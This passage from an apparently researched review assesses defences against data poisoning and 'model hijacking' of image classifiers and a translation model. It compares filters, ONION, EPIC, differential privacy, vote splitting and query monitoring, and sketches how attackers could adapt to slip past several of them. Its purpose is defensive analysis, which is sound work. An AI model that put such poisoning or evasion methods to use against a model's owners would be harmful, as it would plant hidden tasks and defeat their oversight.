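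Other advice assumes some poison will get through. NIST suggests treating models as untrusted parts of a larger system and limiting the damage bad outputs could do. INSS, an Israeli research institute, recommended in 2026 that public agencies check data's origin and integrity earlier, while people are still building datasets and models. It also advised those responsible for government AI systems to assume some poisoning will occur and plan for working under that uncertainty.

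### Which defences cover which routes

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how each defence works, because few of the defences have been tested directly. "Partly" means the defence would stop some attempts or make them harder.

| Defence | Attacker's own site | Expired domain in an index | Edit before a snapshot | Comment on another site | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check at download | No | Yes, if the hash predates the change | No | No | In use, often optional |
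| Random snapshot order | No | No | Partly | No | Proposed |
| Delayed release with corrections | No | No | Partly | No | Proposed |
| Deleting or separately filtering comments | No | No | No | Yes, if the software finds them | Proposed |
| Less weight for pages with open posting | No | No | No | Partly | Proposed |
| Comparing crawls over time | No | No | No | Partly | Proposed |
| Agreement between independent sites | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Proposed |
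| Image-caption filter | Partly | Only if the user runs it again | No | No | In use |
| Rewriting text with a model | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | In use; tested on planted comments |

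## How well do defences tested against hijacking work?

After poisoned samples have got past a collector's checks, the model's owner can still try to clean them, make training less sensitive to them, or catch the attacker's queries later. Six hijacking papers test defences of this kind. In each case the team that designed the attack ran the tests, usually as a short addition to its main experiments, and no team then changed its attack to get around a defence. Shi and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that there were no dedicated defences against hijacking. (Their reference list does include STDLens, a 2023 method whose title calls it "hijacking-resilient", but it is for object detectors that many parties train together.)

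A useful defence would reduce the attack success rate to about the level of guessing and leave the model's utility almost unchanged. Most of the tested defences failed to do one or both.

### Cleaning the pictures

Camouflaged pictures carry the hidden task in small changes to their pixels, so removing fine detail might remove the task too. Salem and colleagues tried this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and ran every query through it before passing the result to the hijacked classifier.

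The hijacking success rate fell from 99% to 11.1% for digits and from 73.7% to 18.4% for faces, not far above guessing. But the classifiers' accuracy at recognising objects fell by 37.2 percentage points in the digit test and 41.6 in the face test, which would leave them right only about half the time.

This loss may be partly due to the test's design, because the classifiers had learned from sharp pictures and then had to label degraded ones. An owner could also clean the training pictures, so that the classifier learned from the kind of picture it would later receive. This might also stop it from learning the hidden task. Salem and colleagues mention cleaning both sets, but report results only for cleaning the queries.

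He and colleagues tested four methods for cleaning pictures on a traffic-sign classifier that had a hidden task of reading house numbers. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Cleaning method | Traffic signs (original task) | House numbers (hidden task) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Wavelet filter | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| Median filter | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| Bilateral filter | 30.6 | 71.2 |
| Autoencoder | 35.7 | 69.8 |

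The first two filters hardly affected the hidden task, and the other two did far more damage to the original task. With the autoencoder, the model would be better at the hidden task than at the original one.

The autoencoder probably did less against this hijack because there were no faint marks for it to remove. He and colleagues' attacker controls the training and leaves the house numbers undisguised. Salem and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to data crawled from the web.

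### Removing suspicious training pictures

Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that looks for pictures unlike others with the same label. The owner takes a clean dataset and computes the average, or centre, of each category. If *μ*ᵧ is the centre for label *y*, the filter keeps a training picture *x* with that label only if

‖*x* − *μ*ᵧ‖ ≤ *r*

where *r* is a cut-off that the owner chooses. The filter reduced the success rate to almost the level of guessing for both hidden tasks, sorting reviews and sorting news, on all three image datasets. It also lowered utility by about 15% on average, presumably because it discarded unusual but genuine pictures.

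This filter probably works because image hijacking requires pictures that don't match their labels. A picture of a horse labelled "airplane" is likely to be far from the centre of the airplanes, whatever text it hides. But the owner needs clean data to compute the centres, and Zhang and colleagues note that such data can be hard to get.

An attacker might get around the filter with the hard-to-identify pictures that Zhang and colleagues suggested for fooling human reviewers. They chose pictures that an ordinary classifier mislabels with high confidence. For example, a dog picture that a classifier labels "cat" with such confidence may well lie near the centre of the cat pictures, and the attacker could use it with that label. Zhang and colleagues did not test these pictures against the filter.

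None of the papers tested a search for near-copies with conflicting labels, which might have caught the published attacks. Zhang's and Salem's teams put each ordinary picture into the training set 40 or 50 times, under several different labels. The versions differ in their pixels, so a search for exact duplicates would miss them. The attacker could respond by starting from more pictures. When Salem and colleagues did this, their success rate for faces fell by only about eight points.

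An owner could also build a disguising network from the published designs and train a detector on its output, much as Foerster and colleagues did with Nightshade. It is unknown whether such a detector would recognise the output of a network that an attacker had built.

### Removing suspicious text

Si and colleagues tested Ditto against ONION, a tool for finding backdoor triggers in text. ONION deletes each word of a sentence in turn, uses a language model to measure how much more natural the rest becomes, and treats the word as suspicious if the improvement is large. For the translator, the researchers ran ONION on 1,000 plain sentences and 1,000 that Ditto had altered, then repeated the test with summaries. The table shows the percentage ONION flagged at four cut-offs.

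| Cut-off | Plain translations | Altered translations | Plain summaries | Altered summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 100 |
| −0.12 | 88.6 | 94.9 | 69.1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 72.3 | 84.9 | 50.6 | 100 |
| 0.066 | 51.1 | 77.2 | 39.7 | 88.2 |

Si and colleagues' conclusion that Ditto can bypass the best current defences seems too strong for summaries. At a cut-off of 0.01, ONION flagged every altered summary and about half of the clean ones. An owner with plenty of data could delete everything it flagged and still have about half of the clean summaries left.

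ONION did worse on translations, but it might still have weakened the hijack. If it removed the same percentages from the whole training set at the highest cut-off, it would discard about 49,000 of the 63,450 poisoned pairs and 2.3 million of the 4.5 million clean ones. That would leave about 14,500 poisoned pairs, or 0.65% of the remaining data. Si and colleagues' tests with less poison suggest that the filter might have lowered the success rate from 85% to between 60% and 76%. But they did not train a model on filtered data, so the filter's effect on either task is unknown.

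A different rule might also have produced fewer false alarms. The paper describes averaging the suspicion scores over each sentence, but its figures fit a rule that flags any sentence with at least one suspicious word. At the highest cut-off, about 3% of the words in plain translations were suspicious. In a sentence of 23 words, the average length in this dataset, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97²³ ≈ 0.50

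which is close to the 51.1% in the table. The altered sentences had about two suspicious words each, compared with 0.7 in the plain ones. Requiring two suspicious words would cut the false alarms to roughly 15%, if such words occur independently, though it would also miss more of the altered sentences.

The attacker could also adapt to this defence by adding ONION's measure to Ditto's score and rejecting candidate sentences that ONION would flag. This would leave less freedom to insert the coded words, but nobody has measured how much it would lower the attack's success rate.

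### Changing how the model trains

Some defences act during training rather than before it. Zhang and colleagues tested one called EPIC. Each training example shifts the model's internal numbers in some direction, and ordinary examples of the same category tend to shift them in similar directions. EPIC repeatedly looks for examples that shift them in a direction few others share, and drops those examples.

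EPIC lowered the success rate when the hidden task was sorting reviews, but Zhang and colleagues, who give the results only as charts, say the hijack still worked in most cases. It likely still worked because hijacking samples aren't isolated. The attacker supplied 1,000 examples for each hidden label, all from the same disguising network, so they may push the model in similar directions and look like their own group.

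Shi and colleagues tested differentially private training, which limits how much the model can learn from any single example. At each step, it caps each example's influence at a fixed size, then adds random noise. The privacy budget, *ε*, sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values require more noise. Shi and colleagues tried six budgets from 0.5 to 16.

With the smallest budgets, the model became useless for both tasks. Performance on both began to recover at a budget of 4, and at 8 it was nearly as good as without the defence. Shi and colleagues found no budget that stopped the hijack and kept the original task working, because the noise affects both tasks alike.

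The mathematics also gives little reason to expect protection against hijacking. Roughly, changing one training example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, and changing *k* examples can change it by at most *e*^(*kε*). With *ε* = 1 and ten poisoned examples, that factor is already about 22,000, so the limit is too loose to be useful against the hundreds or thousands of examples in a hijack. Shi and colleagues' test was also hard for the defence because the attacker had supplied all of the training data.

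### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Another approach comes with a mathematical guarantee. The owner splits the training set into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate model on each, and answers every query by a vote among the models. The rule for assigning an item to a part must depend only on that item, so that adding poison doesn't move other items to different parts.

Suppose there are 1,000 models, and for some picture 700 vote "cat", 200 vote "dog" and the rest vote for other labels. One poisoned item can affect only one model. At worst it turns a vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which narrows the lead of 500 by two. After 249 such changes, "cat" would still win by 451 to 449, and the 250th would produce a tie. Fewer than 250 poisoned items therefore can't have changed the answer. If the winner has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up has *v*₂, the guarantee covers any number of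 poisoned items *n* for which

*n* < (*v*₁ − *v*₂) / 2

None of the six papers tested this method, but the formula shows why it would fail at the poisoning rates they used. Even if all *k* models agree, the guarantee covers fewer than *k*/2 poisoned items, so an owner would need more than 2*n* models to withstand *n* of them. At a poisoning rate of *p*, the training set contains *n*/*p* items, so dividing it evenly among the models would give each one fewer than 1/(2*p*) items.

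| Hijack | Poisoned items | Poisoning rate | Models needed | Training items per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in an object classifier | 10,000 | 17% | More than 20,000 | Fewer than 3 |
| News topics in a digit classifier | 5,000 | 7.7% | More than 10,000 | About 6 |
| Review sentiment in a translator | 63,450 | 1.4% | More than 126,900 | About 36 |

Three pictures are too few to train a useful classifier, and so are 36 sentence pairs for a translation model. Combining translations by vote is also hard, because the models would rarely produce exactly the same sentence.

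The guarantee covers one answer at a time, so it doesn't rule out a hidden task either. The owner can check the margin of the vote on their own test pictures, but doesn't have the attacker's disguised ones. A wide margin can also make the attacker's answer look safe if the owner doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned. If 10,000 of 60,000 training pictures are poisoned and the owner divides all 60,000 among 1,000 models, each model gets about 10 poisoned pictures and 50 clean ones. If the models managed to learn the hidden task from so few, most would vote "cat" for a disguised 3, and the owner wouldn't know that the amount of poison was far above the guarantee's limit.

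### Checking queries one at a time

An owner can also wait until the model is in use and look for unusual queries. One simple check is how certain the model is. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gives to label *i*, the entropy of its answer is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

With ten labels, the entropy is 0 if the model puts all the probability on one label and about 2.3 if it spreads the probability evenly. The owner could pick a cut-off and reject queries on one side of it, hoping that disguised pictures make the model unusually certain or uncertain.

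Salem and colleagues compared the entropy of ordinary and disguised pictures and found that the two ranges overlapped. Any cut-off that caught many disguised pictures would also have rejected many ordinary ones. The overlap is unsurprising, because the model had trained on thousands of disguised pictures and could classify them as confidently as ordinary pictures of cats and trucks. The owner would also need examples of both kinds to choose a cut-off.

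Shi and colleagues also tried a more elaborate check called STRIP, which lays other pictures over each query and measures the entropy of the model's predictions. A backdoor trigger usually survives the overlay, so the model keeps predicting the attacker's label with unusually low entropy. With their hijack, the entropy was much the same as for harmless pictures. They explain that the overlay disrupts the fragile hidden pattern, leaving the model as uncertain as it would be with an ordinary picture.

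If small disturbances break the hidden pattern, the owner could look for queries whose label changes when the picture is slightly altered. *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests a check of this kind called feature squeezing. The owner simplifies each query, runs both versions through the model and rejects the query if the outputs differ too much.

In these tests, the attacker joins a group that trains a model together, uses a copy of the shared model to compute a pattern for each hidden category, and later adds these patterns to the queries. The attacker doesn't poison any data, so the results may not apply to a poisoned web crawl. The table gives accuracy in percent for two models with a hidden digit-reading task.

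| Check | Ten-category model: original task | Ten-category model: hidden task | 100-category model: original task | 100-category model: hidden task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 92.8 | 54.6 | 79.8 |
| Lenient | 86.4 | 89.3 | 49.7 | 57.7 |
| Strict | 57.4 | 12.2 | 23.9 | 11.8 |

The strict setting stopped the hijack but rejected so many ordinary pictures that the model lost a third or more of its accuracy. Li and colleagues report only these two settings, so a setting in between might be a better compromise.

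### Looking for patterns across queries

Li and colleagues had much more success with a check that compares several queries. Their attacker doesn't know which pattern fits a new picture, so the attacker submits one copy with each pattern, which makes nine copies in the ten-category test. The model gives the same spare label to every copy whose pattern doesn't fit, so the copy with the right pattern stands out. A model owner who receives all the copies can compare their features and look for a single outlier.

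This check reduced the success rate from 92.8% to 11.6% in the ten-category test, and to between 10% and 12% across all eight combinations of tasks and models. Li and colleagues say the check has no effect on the original task, so they give no figures for utility. They also don't report how often it would flag an innocent user, such as someone who uploads several similar photographs at once.

The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could send the copies at different times, mixed in with other people's queries, and they did not test the check under those conditions. The check would also be of little use against hijacks that rely on poisoned data, because a Camouflager needs only one query for each answer.

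The owner could still find signs of those hijacks in the query logs. Because the attacker hides each digit in a random picture, the returned label would match what the picture shows only about one time in ten. If staff reviewed 20 queries per account for a classifier that is 89% accurate, they would find about two wrong answers for an ordinary account and about 18 for the attacker's. The owner could automate this review by running logged pictures through a second model trained on trusted data and looking for accounts where the two models often disagree.

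The attacker couldn't choose matching pictures without knowing the answers in advance, but could use pictures that are hard to identify, spread the queries over many accounts, or send only a few. The owner would also have to keep users' pictures long enough to review them, which many users might not accept. None of the hijacking papers tested this kind of monitoring.

Ditto would be much harder to find in this way. Its queries are ordinary film reviews or news articles, so sending them to a translation service looks like normal use. The only evidence is in the wording of the translations. An owner could compare them with another translator's, but translations differ for many innocent reasons. They could also look for unusual frequencies of common words on particular subjects, but without the attacker's lists they wouldn't know which words or subjects to check.

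### Scanning and repairing a finished model

None of the six papers includes a test of a backdoor scanner on a hijacked model or an attempt to repair such a model. Existing tools may not work, because many scanners search for a trigger, typically a small change that makes the model give the same label to almost any input. Hijacking an image classifier doesn't create such a trigger, because the label given to a disguised image depends on what the image hides.

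One repair method removes parts of the network that do little on clean data, in the hope that the planted behaviour depends on them. Zhang and colleagues hijacked a simple network that appeared to have little spare capacity, which suggests that this method may not work, though they did not test it on a hijacked model.

The most promising evidence that a hijacked model can be repaired comes from Li and colleagues' study of shared training, in which 50 participants trained a model over 200 rounds. To compare earlier attacks with their own, they adapted the methods of Salem's and Si's teams and had one participant use them to poison the model in round 150. By the end of training, the hidden task's success rate was only 5% to 22%. Li and colleagues argue that clean updates in the later rounds removed the hijack.

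They don't report the success rate immediately after the poisoning, however, so the hijack may never have been strong. The attacker also had only one round to influence the model, whereas poison in a crawled dataset stays there, and the model may see it repeatedly throughout training. Continuing to train on clean data might still help, as it gradually weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but the owner would need enough trusted data. The owner would also have trouble telling when the repair was complete, because they couldn't measure accuracy on a task they didn't know existed.
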